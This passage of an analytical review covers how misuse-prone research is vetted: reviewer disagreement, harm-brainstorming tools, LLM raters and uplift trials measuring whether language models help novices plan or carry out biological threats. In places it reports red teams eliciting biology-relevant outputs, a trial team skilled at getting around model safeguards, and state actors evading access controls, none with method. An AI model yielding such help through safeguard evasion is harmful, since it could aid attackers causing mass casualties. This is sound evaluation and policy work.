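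One objection to the principle is that progress often depends on people who defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may mainly remember the unilateral acts that turned out well, and that a vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. They accept that the principle would make matters worse where people already defer too much. That danger seems small in AI research, where publishing first brings rewards. It is greater on a committee where any one member can block a paper, because the most pessimistic member then decides and harmless papers will be blocked.

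### Authors as judges of their own work

It is optimistic to assume that errors are random, because the people who fill in a checklist benefit from answering "no". Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, observe that researchers seldom get tenure for papers they refrain from publishing. Researchers are probably most tempted to overlook the most serious risks, since a result that would greatly help fraudsters is often impressive. If half of the authors whose papers should be flagged convince themselves to answer "no", the checklist's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, and the ethics reviewers see only 4 of the 10 concerning papers.

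Rappert mentions a proposal from a research centre in Maryland to have independent peers, including people with security expertise, review research for potential misuse. This would remove the author's conflict of interest but might not make review much stricter. Rappert argues that reviewers generally take the benefits of research for granted but expect anyone who raises a risk to substantiate it. Reviewers also assess one project at a time, and most projects build on published work, so it is easy to argue that any single paper adds little.

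### When a misuse analysis helps an attacker

Authors who describe possible misuse candidly can also make it more likely. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to an idea increases risk even though the idea is already public. An adversary has to work out which of the countless ways to do harm are most promising, and a good misuse analysis helps with that. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which was prompted by US concern about bioterrorism to start a biological weapons programme.

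How much an analysis helps an attacker depends on its detail. The voice lab would tell fraudsters nothing new by writing that they could imitate a victim's relatives, but a list of banks whose voice-recognition systems accepted the copied voices would be valuable to them. Working demonstrations are riskier still. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard when reporting a weakness, because proving it in practice may add to the danger. Red teams therefore face a trade-off, since a successful attack is the most convincing evidence of a weakness but also the most useful thing for attackers to copy.

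Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea suggest to an adversary that it is worth pursuing, and Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over whether to release a paper advertises its contents. They also describe researchers who in 2013 withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin because no antitoxin seemed to work against it, which limited how many groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually examined the strain, their results contradicted the earlier findings about the toxin's novelty and resistance to antitoxins, so withholding the sequence had probably prolonged a false alarm.

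For most projects, the sensible compromise is to write a full version for whoever decides on the release and a shorter one for the public, as with a red team's report.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

A reviewer who correctly finds misuse potential still has to decide what to do about it, because the people who protect others from misuse also read papers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines which side gains more. For attackers, it matters whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The same is true of defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. The table applies some of these conditions to a typical software flaw and to the voice lab's method:

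| Condition | Software flaw | Copying a voice from ten seconds of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would get it anyway | Often, since flaws are fairly easy to find | Skilled groups might, but most fraudsters would not |
| Attackers can apply it | Easily, if the publication includes working code | Easily with the weights, with difficulty from the paper alone |
| A solution exists | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Only partial ones, such as calling the relative back |
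| The solution spreads | Often through automatic updates | Slowly, because families and banks must change their habits |

The attackers who gain most from research are capable enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It differs for each part of a release. A new insight, for example, mainly helps experts who had narrowly missed it. The voice lab could therefore publish its measurements, which banks need, and withhold the weights, which would mostly help unskilled fraudsters.

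Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which are hard to change. Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits beyond security, such as scientific progress, so a paper that would harm security more than it helps may still be worth publishing.

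Some researchers who released text generators in 2019 took the opposite view. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Grover could also help detect machine-written text. But when the team filtered out the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, so a freely available detector can help attackers too. Detecting telephone fraud might also require software that monitors private calls.

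The argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing is harder to settle. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard it and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, because otherwise every lab can use the others as an excuse. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* relies partly on a version of this argument, that the threat is already commercial, and adds that withholding the measurements would leave platforms and policymakers unable to judge its severity. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the right one for a conference or funder that sets rules for many labs. But a single lab that knows a rival will publish next month gains little by holding back, and its patients would wait a month longer for any benefit.

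*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models part of this debate. Withholding delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders need 1.43. After one year, about 61% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute, so immediate release would help more defenders than sophisticated adversaries. However, opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes, would get nearly the full benefit of a release. Most of the voice lab's fraudsters are in this group. The rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies the paper compares is best under some set of them.

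In the model, giving defenders a head start may help less than hoped, because it works only if they install protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If banks took a year on average to install protection and the lab released the weights after a year, a typical bank would have about a 44% chance of being protected in time, using Commey's baseline rate for adversaries.

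Cryptography is a more favourable case because a solution already exists. The "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics, and organisations can switch to them without knowing how the attacks work. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore urge everyone to switch quickly while withholding their methods. They still revealed that the attacks were possible, and Bostrom points out that learning something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it.

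## Experiments on reviewers, checklists and brainstorming tools

An experiment is needed to test an assumption such as reviewers catching 75% of concerning papers. The few experiments that exist mostly measure things that are easier to measure than whether reviewers catch misuse, such as whether they agree with one another or how many harms people can list with help from software.

### How experts and students judged four projects

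Greene and colleagues recruited 18 people with experience of reviewing dual-use research and 49 students of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to do new things. In 2021, both groups assessed past projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams spend a summer on a project of their own. A pilot survey of other experts helped to pick four that seemed worrying enough to review but different enough to draw different verdicts:

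| Project | Possible misuse | Experts who would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Insects that carry protective viruses to crops | Spreading harmful viruses the same way | 2 of 8 |
| Proteins with artificial building blocks | Designing new toxins, or evading the screening of DNA orders | None |
| A fungus that evades the immune system of cockroaches | Making other pathogens more dangerous | None |
| Bacteria that produce psilocybin, a hallucinogen | Making or stealing illegal drugs | 1 of 8 |

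Participants could assess as many of the four projects as they liked, and each project received 8 to 11 expert reviews and 27 to 30 student reviews. For each project, they read a packet of four to eight pages, then answered questions from a US government guide about what harm the work could do, how likely that harm was and what benefits might outweigh it. They then rated the overall risk of misuse from 1 to 5 and said which of the study's eight measures the team should take, the strongest being to stop the project.

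On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts gave lower ratings than the students on average (2.3 against 2.9), but Greene and colleagues found no sign that the experts agreed with each other more than the students did. With so few experts, the study could have missed a modest difference in agreement.

Some of the disagreement probably came from different interpretations of the question. Students rated the psilocybin project 3.5 on average and experts rated it 1.8, perhaps because the groups disagreed about whether making illegal drugs counts as dual use. The Dutch Quickscan avoids this problem by listing opiate-producing yeast among its examples, and a sentence about illegal drugs in this experiment's instructions would also have avoided it.

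Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the measures, only slightly more than expected by chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%, and two people who each picked 30% of the measures at random would agree on 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²). Cohen's kappa is therefore only about 0.05, though this is a rough figure because it pools all the projects and measures. Agreement was highest, at 81%, on whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because experts rarely recommended either. On the other six measures it was 53%.

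The study has no correct ratings to compare the reviewers' against, but iGEM's response to one project offers a hint. The team behind the cockroach fungus had built in a genetic kill switch to limit its spread, but had not addressed dual use. iGEM considers the project a near miss and afterwards added new policies on gain-of-function work. Participants, who did not know this, rated it the least risky of the four, and the experts gave it an average of 1.6. The ratings alone can't settle whether the reviewers missed something or the organisers were worried more by the gap in their own rules than by the fungus.

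Greene and colleagues found no significant link between people's excitement about a project, or familiarity with its topic, and how safe they considered it. They had expected excited or familiar people to consider it safer. The result is mildly reassuring about outside reviewers, but it is weak evidence about researchers who fill in a checklist on their own work, since nobody in the study stood to gain from a low rating.

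The experiment probably overstates how much reviewers disagree in practice. Participants worked alone and could not ask the teams questions, and several complained that they had too little information. The projects were also borderline cases. iGEM's rules exclude work with the most dangerous pathogens, the researchers had used a pilot survey to remove projects that raised little concern, and US policy would not have required a formal review of any of the four. However, the researchers reduced four possible answers about each measure to "endorsed" or "not endorsed", which may have hidden some disagreement. They recommend adding clearly safe and clearly dangerous projects to future studies, which would also give a first estimate of sensitivity and specificity, at least for easy cases.

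### What a panel of five can miss

Institutions usually review research in groups, and a group can correct one member's mistake if another notices it. Greene and colleagues therefore calculated how often a panel would include nobody with a particular concern. If a share *q* of experts have the concern, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of *n* experts includes none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Two of eight experts wanted to stop the insect project. A panel of five, the minimum under the US policy of the time, would have a (6/8)⁵, or 23.7%, chance of including nobody who shared their view. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is (7/8)⁵, or 51.3%. The chance falls slowly as panels grow, and to bring it below 5%, an institution would need 11 members for the insect project and 23 for the psilocybin project. It would be easier to ask one member of a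 small panel to argue for stopping, whatever that person believes.

These percentages are only illustrations, because eight experts are too few for an estimate. If two of the eight hold a view, the true share among all experts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%, and the chance that no one on a panel of five holds it could be anywhere from 85% to under 1%. Institutions also don't choose their panels at random, since a good chair looks for people who will disagree and a careless one appoints colleagues who think alike.

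A lone dissenter may not change the outcome. If a quarter of experts would stop the insect project and panels of five decided by majority vote without discussion, about 10% of panels would stop it, so the decision would depend on which university the team belonged to.

Discussion could make panels more consistent, but it can also entrench a shared mistake. Greene and colleagues point to research on group polarisation, the tendency of people who already agree to become more certain as they talk. They also cite anecdotal reports that institutional panels approve nearly every project. This could be because the panels lack dissenters, or because nearly every project is harmless.

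Greene and colleagues suggest that panel members form an opinion in private and share it in full before the discussion starts, so that a confident or senior colleague does not sway the others. They also suggest that reviewers state on the review form the specific harm they have in mind and how it would come about. Two reviewers of the voice-copying model might both rate its risk as 4, one because of telephone fraud and the other because of faked military orders. Those two harms need different precautions.

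### Whether filling in a form changes anyone's mind

The same experiment included a small test of whether the questions from the US guide changed students' risk ratings. Students rated each project right after reading about it and again after answering the questions. Greene and colleagues had expected the questions to shift some ratings, for instance by making students notice how little they knew. The average rating hardly changed, overall or for any single project.

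This is weak evidence that such forms are useless. The researchers tested the average change, so students who became more worried could have cancelled out those who became less worried. The packets were also condensed from a safety form that each iGEM team had to complete, so the students had read a self-assessment before they gave their first rating, and the questions may have added little to it. The test included no experts and no one reviewing their own project, as most researchers do when they fill in a checklist.

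There is similarly little evidence on impact assessment forms for AI. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that few researchers have tested such forms, although some governments already require them. In this classroom study, teams completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary product, either a general video chatbot or one that interviews job applicants. The researchers concluded that the forms could help people imagine and reduce harms. The study doesn't show whether developers with deadlines would answer as carefully as the students did.

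### Tools that help researchers list harms

Researchers who answer a form honestly can still fail to think of a danger, so several teams have built software that supplies examples.

Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built BLIP, a searchable collection of the undesirable effects of digital technology. They gathered 42,405 articles on social media, voice assistants and virtual reality from technology magazines. They then used language models to pick out about 2,600 that discussed such effects, summarise them and sort them by area of life, such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 summaries and found 42 accurate.

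To test BLIP, they asked nine computer scientists to list undesirable consequences of technology in their own field. Participants first relied on memory, then searched online, and then used BLIP, adding only new items at each step. They had up to 15 minutes for each, but all of them ran out of ideas sooner:

| Step | Average time | New consequences | New consequences per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
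| Memory | 7.5 minutes | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Online search | 8.2 minutes | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| BLIP | 10.5 minutes | 7.0 | 0.7 |

Every participant used BLIP last, after running out of obvious answers, so seven more answers is impressive. The answers found with BLIP also covered a wider range of topics than those from memory or search. One social media specialist, who had already listed 17 consequences, realised only when using BLIP that governments could censor people by having posts deleted. But participants could copy what they read. The experiment shows that people with a catalogue of harms can write a longer list, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they become better at foreseeing harms missing from the catalogue.

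In a second study, six doctoral students used BLIP on their own projects. They took 13 minutes on average and bookmarked about eight relevant articles each. One student, who was adding users' preferences to a model, had not considered that too much personalisation could cause problems. All six agreed that BLIP would be useful to others in their area, but only four agreed it was useful for their own project, and three said they would use it again. A robotics researcher felt unqualified to deal with economic consequences. Pang and colleagues concluded that a tool alone won't make researchers feel responsible for these problems.

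*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) produces new examples of harm instead of collecting old ones. The method starts with a table with a row for each group an AI system affects and a column for each way the system could go wrong. For every cell, the software writes the start of a short story, such as "you applied for a job and the system wrongly rejected you", and people or a language model complete it with a harm. In tests on five systems, including ones for hiring, lending and diagnosing disease, 98 online workers and the language model GPT-3 together produced 4,113 answers. The researchers judged only 7% of these not meaningful, usually because they made no sense.

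The workers and GPT-3 found about the same number of kinds of harm, but not exactly the same ones. For the hiring system, each source produced about 11 kinds per affected group, and the two together produced 13.6. Some of that gain is expected because the combined list contained more answers. Nine responsible AI professionals then looked at the results and found harms they thought they would have missed. They also pointed out that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reading through them, which could be demanding too.

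The result most relevant to misuse review, reported in a footnote, is that in early trials both the workers and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses of the system whenever a story left open what people would do with its output. Buçinca and colleagues were looking for the consequences of errors, so they rewrote the stories to specify the use. This suited their purpose but steered the answers away from misuse. The table's columns also list errors, but a fraudster needs the voice-copying model to work correctly. A lab could adapt the method by replacing the errors with attackers' aims, such as stealing money or discrediting someone, and leaving the use unspecified in the stories.

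*Farsight* (2024) comes closest to a proper trial. It tests an add-on, also called Farsight, for developers writing instructions for a language model. The add-on shows news reports of related incidents and suggests possible uses of the developer's application, the people affected and the harms that might follow. The researchers randomly assigned 42 Google employees, most of them engineers or product managers, to use Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a document that combined existing guidance on imagining harms. Before and after using their tool on one application, participants listed, without help, the harms of a similar pair of applications.

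| Tool | Participants | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.4 |
| Simpler version | 14 | +3.0 |
| Guidance document | 14 | −0.1 |

Participants worked alone in the final task and couldn't copy from the software, so this is better evidence of learning than the BLIP result. However, it only covers the next ten minutes, because nobody tested the participants again later. The researchers also tested whether each group's change differed from zero instead of comparing the changes between groups, although the gap between the software and the document is large.

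Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the extra harms no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters barely agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in quality.

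Farsight has a separate tab for misuse, and both versions did more than the document to make participants think about people such as scammers and hackers. For an app that helps with mathematics, Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers could use the app to explain complex investment schemes to victims. Some participants found this relevant, and others thought it far-fetched. One said that learning about misuse without being able to stop it was making them anxious. The researchers later added links to safety guidance.

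*RiskLens* (2026), which presents a newer tool, says such systems have established the value of combining concrete accounts of harm with reflection. The evidence doesn't establish this for misuse, because all three teams counted or sorted harms of every kind and none checked whether participants had found the most important misuse. If the voice lab listed 15 harms, including lost work for actors and poor copies of some dialects, but left out telephone fraud, it would score well in these studies and fail a misuse review. In a better test, researchers would take an older project whose misuse has since been documented by investigators, describe it to participants without names, and count how many think of that misuse.

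Newer tools make users less likely to overlook malicious uses. The software in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prompts a language model for one specific risk at a time and assigns each risk to one of six categories, including malicious uses. If that category is empty, the user at least has a reason to ask why.

### A test with an answer key

Software security has a list of right answers to score against, which the studies of research review lack. Developers use threat modelling to look for weaknesses in a planned system. A popular version, Microsoft's STRIDE, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, look up which kinds of threat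 apply to each part, and work through a catalogue of specific threats to decide which are real.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2013), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE in small teams to a newspaper's online publishing system. Two of the researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied, then scored the teams' reports. In the third year of the study, they repeated the exercise with a version of the system that already had some security measures, and only one researcher scored the reports.

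| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average working time per team | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats that teams missed | 64% | 69% |

A reader could trust most of the threats listed in such a report, but could not assume that the system was safe from threats it left out. In the first two years, average sensitivity, the share of applicable threats found, was 36%. This counts threats within one system, not projects. Sensitivity also varied widely between teams. One team found all but two of the applicable threats but also listed 15 wrong ones, while another found 8 and missed 52.

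The students did not seem to notice how much they had missed. They rated each step of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who relies on self-assessment, because a team could find the work easy and still miss many threats.

Teams that worked longer did not find more threats either. This suggests an institution might do better with several short, separate reviews than one long one. If each team finds 36% of the threats and the teams miss threats independently, two teams together would find 59% and three would find 74%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because teams tend to find the same obvious threats.

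Scandariato and colleagues call their study descriptive, and no group worked without STRIDE, so the figures can't show whether the method helped. It may have helped in the third year. Before using STRIDE, all four teams neglected the rules for checking users' identities, although the assignment asked for them. Afterwards they specified hard-to-guess passwords, protected connections and time limits on logins. The teams had also had more practice by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Later researchers have run controlled experiments, but the one repeated in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares versions of STRIDE with each other.

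It is hard to say how well these numbers apply to misuse review. Experienced reviewers might do better than the students, who had only a few lectures on the method. But the students had the catalogue in front of them, and the researchers scored them only on threats it contained. A lab about to release a voice model has no catalogue of everything a criminal might do with it. The closest equivalent would be a list of frauds that banks and police already know about, which would leave out new ones.

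### Language models as raters

If experts are scarce and disagree with each other, a conference might consider having a language model rate its papers. Researchers have already used one to scan biology papers on the preprint server bioRxiv. A model can process thousands of papers overnight and apply the same instructions to each, but different models may rate the same paper differently.

Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, had three models score 153 descriptions of how someone could misuse published work in language technology. The models rated harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the three:

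| Model | Average overall score, by group of 51 descriptions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 to 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 to 4.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.54 to 3.79 |

The models' scores were closest on harmfulness and differed more on whether the misuse would work. A conference that followed up every case with an overall score of at least 4 would examine nearly all the cases if it used GPT-4.1, and at most half if it used Gemini. Some of the gap may come from models misreading the descriptions. In one case, Gemini and Grok correctly reported that the description didn't name a dataset, while GPT-4.1 reported that it did.

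Hashemi and colleagues describe this as strong disagreement and conclude that human judgement remains essential. Their averages support only the narrower conclusion that some models are stricter than others. Two teachers can differ by a whole grade on every essay and still rank the essays in the same order. If the models differ in the same way, a conference could correct for it by setting a different cut-off for each model. If they rank the cases differently, no cut-off would help. Checking this requires comparing the models' scores case by case, as kappa does for human reviewers.

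The experiment also had no human ratings to compare with and no harmless cases. The researchers had chosen papers with high potential for misuse, and every description set out a harmful plan, so the scores can't show how often the models would wrongly flag harmless work. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may read more carefully and agree more often. Before relying on a model, a conference should have it score papers that experts have already discussed, most of them harmless, and check which ones it would have flagged.

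## Trials that test red teams' predictions

When a red team concludes that a model would help an attacker, it is predicting what people could do with the model. Researchers can check the prediction with an uplift trial, in which two groups of volunteers do the same task, one with the model and the other with only ordinary resources. Several of the largest trials concern biology.

### How an uplift trial works

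The volunteers should resemble the attackers the researchers are worried about. The researchers assign the volunteers to two groups at random, so that skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. Both groups can use the internet, which is the baseline, and one group can also use the model. Assessors then score the work without knowing who had the model.

Researchers can measure a trial's outcome by having experts score written plans. Scores can reveal small differences, but nobody knows how many points separate a harmless plan from a dangerous one. Counting how many people complete a practical task gives a clearer answer, but reveals little if almost everyone fails. In that case, researchers can look at how far each person got.

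A trial also needs enough people, because a small one may find no statistically significant difference even when the model helps. Researchers usually call a difference significant if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the model had no effect. A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when the model helps by a given amount. In the voice lab's invented test, 40 listeners per group are plenty to detect a rise from 10% to 55% in the share who are fooled. For 80% power to detect a rise from 55% to 60%, the lab would need about 1,500 per group.

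### Two early trials of attack planning

For the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers planned a biological attack on paper. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their scores and revised them. The overall score was the geometric mean of biological and operational feasibility, so a plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

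Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 points and those made without one averaged 3.52, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the model's effect. There was therefore no sign of uplift, but the results are compatible with a modest amount.

Results from three extra teams showed how much scores depended on the members' skills. Two of these teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They came last and third from last among the 15 teams, although both had a model. The third team was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and got the highest score, 5.24, but it owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by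 more than half a point on average. With only four internet-only teams, differences in members' skills could easily hide the effect of having a model.

One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards rather than its abilities.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger and much shorter trial of GPT-4. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Each worked alone on five written tasks, in sessions of up to five hours. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that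 had analysed gain-of-function research, wrote the tasks and scored the answers.

On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. A trial that tests many outcomes will show some differences by chance, so OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Neither gain was significant after the correction. The gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that outcome.

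OpenAI argues that standard statistical methods suit this purpose poorly because they mainly guard against false alarms, while missing a dangerous model could do much more harm. A larger trial would be less likely to miss one, but OpenAI kept its own trial small partly because every participant would learn something about making biological threats.

### Novices in a real laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether someone can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with minimal experience, who worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters against dangerous questions, and 76 to use the internet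 alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but nobody received instructions for the laboratory tasks. Three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) modelled the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Few people in either group completed all three:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
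| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

The main result was close to no difference, but its confidence interval includes anything from models cutting success by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. The secondary results mostly favoured the models. Participants with a model succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The result for regular attenders was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests because it excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of many comparisons.

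After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a fivefold benefit looks very unlikely for these people and these models.

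Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had little statistical power. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have needed at least 250 people per group, more than three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate itself.

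Two in five participants never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text can only describe.

Poor hands-on skills explain only part of the failure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared participants' notebooks with their conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the cloning task, 56 people with models had seemed to choose the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and by their final attempt only 29 were using a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.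 Models had often given wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to the newer models, although they may not produce a large uplift either, since someone with better advice could still fail at the bench.

### How the trials compare with red teams and written tests

Before the early trials, red teams had shown that models like GPT-4 could be made to produce information relevant to biological threats. Mouton and colleagues saw such outputs too, but found that they generally matched what was already on the internet. The red teams were right about what the models would output, but the trials found that this information added little or nothing.

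The contrast was sharper in 2025. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, did better than 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an article by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026). Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4, another of the models, with expert red teams, written tests and its own planning trials. The company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

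The written test measured what o3 knew when an expert had phrased the question. A novice has to know what to ask, notice a wrong answer and then carry out the right one in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) helps to separate the first two problems from the third by using only computer-based tasks. On eight sets of these tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Yet models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost even without any laboratory work.

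The laboratory trial gives strong reason not to use high scores on written tests to predict what novices can do. It is weaker evidence against the red teams, because Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out dangerous help, and that is consistent with the trial's main confidence interval, which extends to a 2.6-fold increase.

### Do red teams overstate the danger?

Sceptics of red teaming can point out that all three trials measured less uplift than the alarming outputs suggested, and that the laboratory trial found less than even the forecasters expected. Red teamers are often specialists, who can correct a model's mistakes without noticing how much they contribute. OpenAI also found that a quick internet search turns up detailed instructions for making biological threats, yet bioterrorism has been rare, which suggests that information is seldom the main obstacle.

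Researchers who distrust the reassuring results reply that the trials were too small to detect moderate effects and too slow to keep up with new models. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and within two months Anthropic reported on a much more capable model. The laboratory trial also tested only novices. Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

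Some attackers may not be novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disrupted five cases in which people might have been using its models to support biological weapons work. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but it linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern" who routinely got around its access controls. A trial of undergraduates provides almost no evidence of how much a model would help people like these.

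On balance, the trials justify doubt about written tests and about red teamers' guesses of what novices could do in a laboratory in 2025, but they don't justify treating newer models as safe. None of the three trials tested experienced people in the laboratory, where they could more easily catch a model's errors, and newer models make fewer of the errors that held novices back. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models, more participants and a group of trained biologists would be more informative than further debate about the original trial.

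### How developers decide in the meantime

Developers have to decide on releases before such a trial could finish. OpenAI says it is not acceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding what safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help, for example, a team of experts with moderate resources create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

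In April 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate Claude Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant that it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist. The company had decided that a median of at least 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1, and that 4s from a third of the experts, and from at least three people, would be a sign of CB-2. The median was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

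Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which people with biology doctorates designed catastrophic scenarios. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas the red team's specialists could usually work with the model towards a largely feasible plan. Anthropic notes that such specialists can already find credible routes to catastrophic harm, so this difference doesn't measure the model's contribution. The company therefore relied mainly on the experts' ratings of uplift, which are estimates made without a control group. It measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, so small improvements from one model to the next still add up.

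Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied the matching safeguards anyway. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 because its strategic judgement and open-ended scientific reasoning were weak. It acknowledged that the threshold's phrase "significant help", read very literally, already covered this model and many others, and said it would probably revise the wording. Its narrower reading is defensible, but Anthropic was interpreting its own rule, and a stricter reading would have counted against its product.

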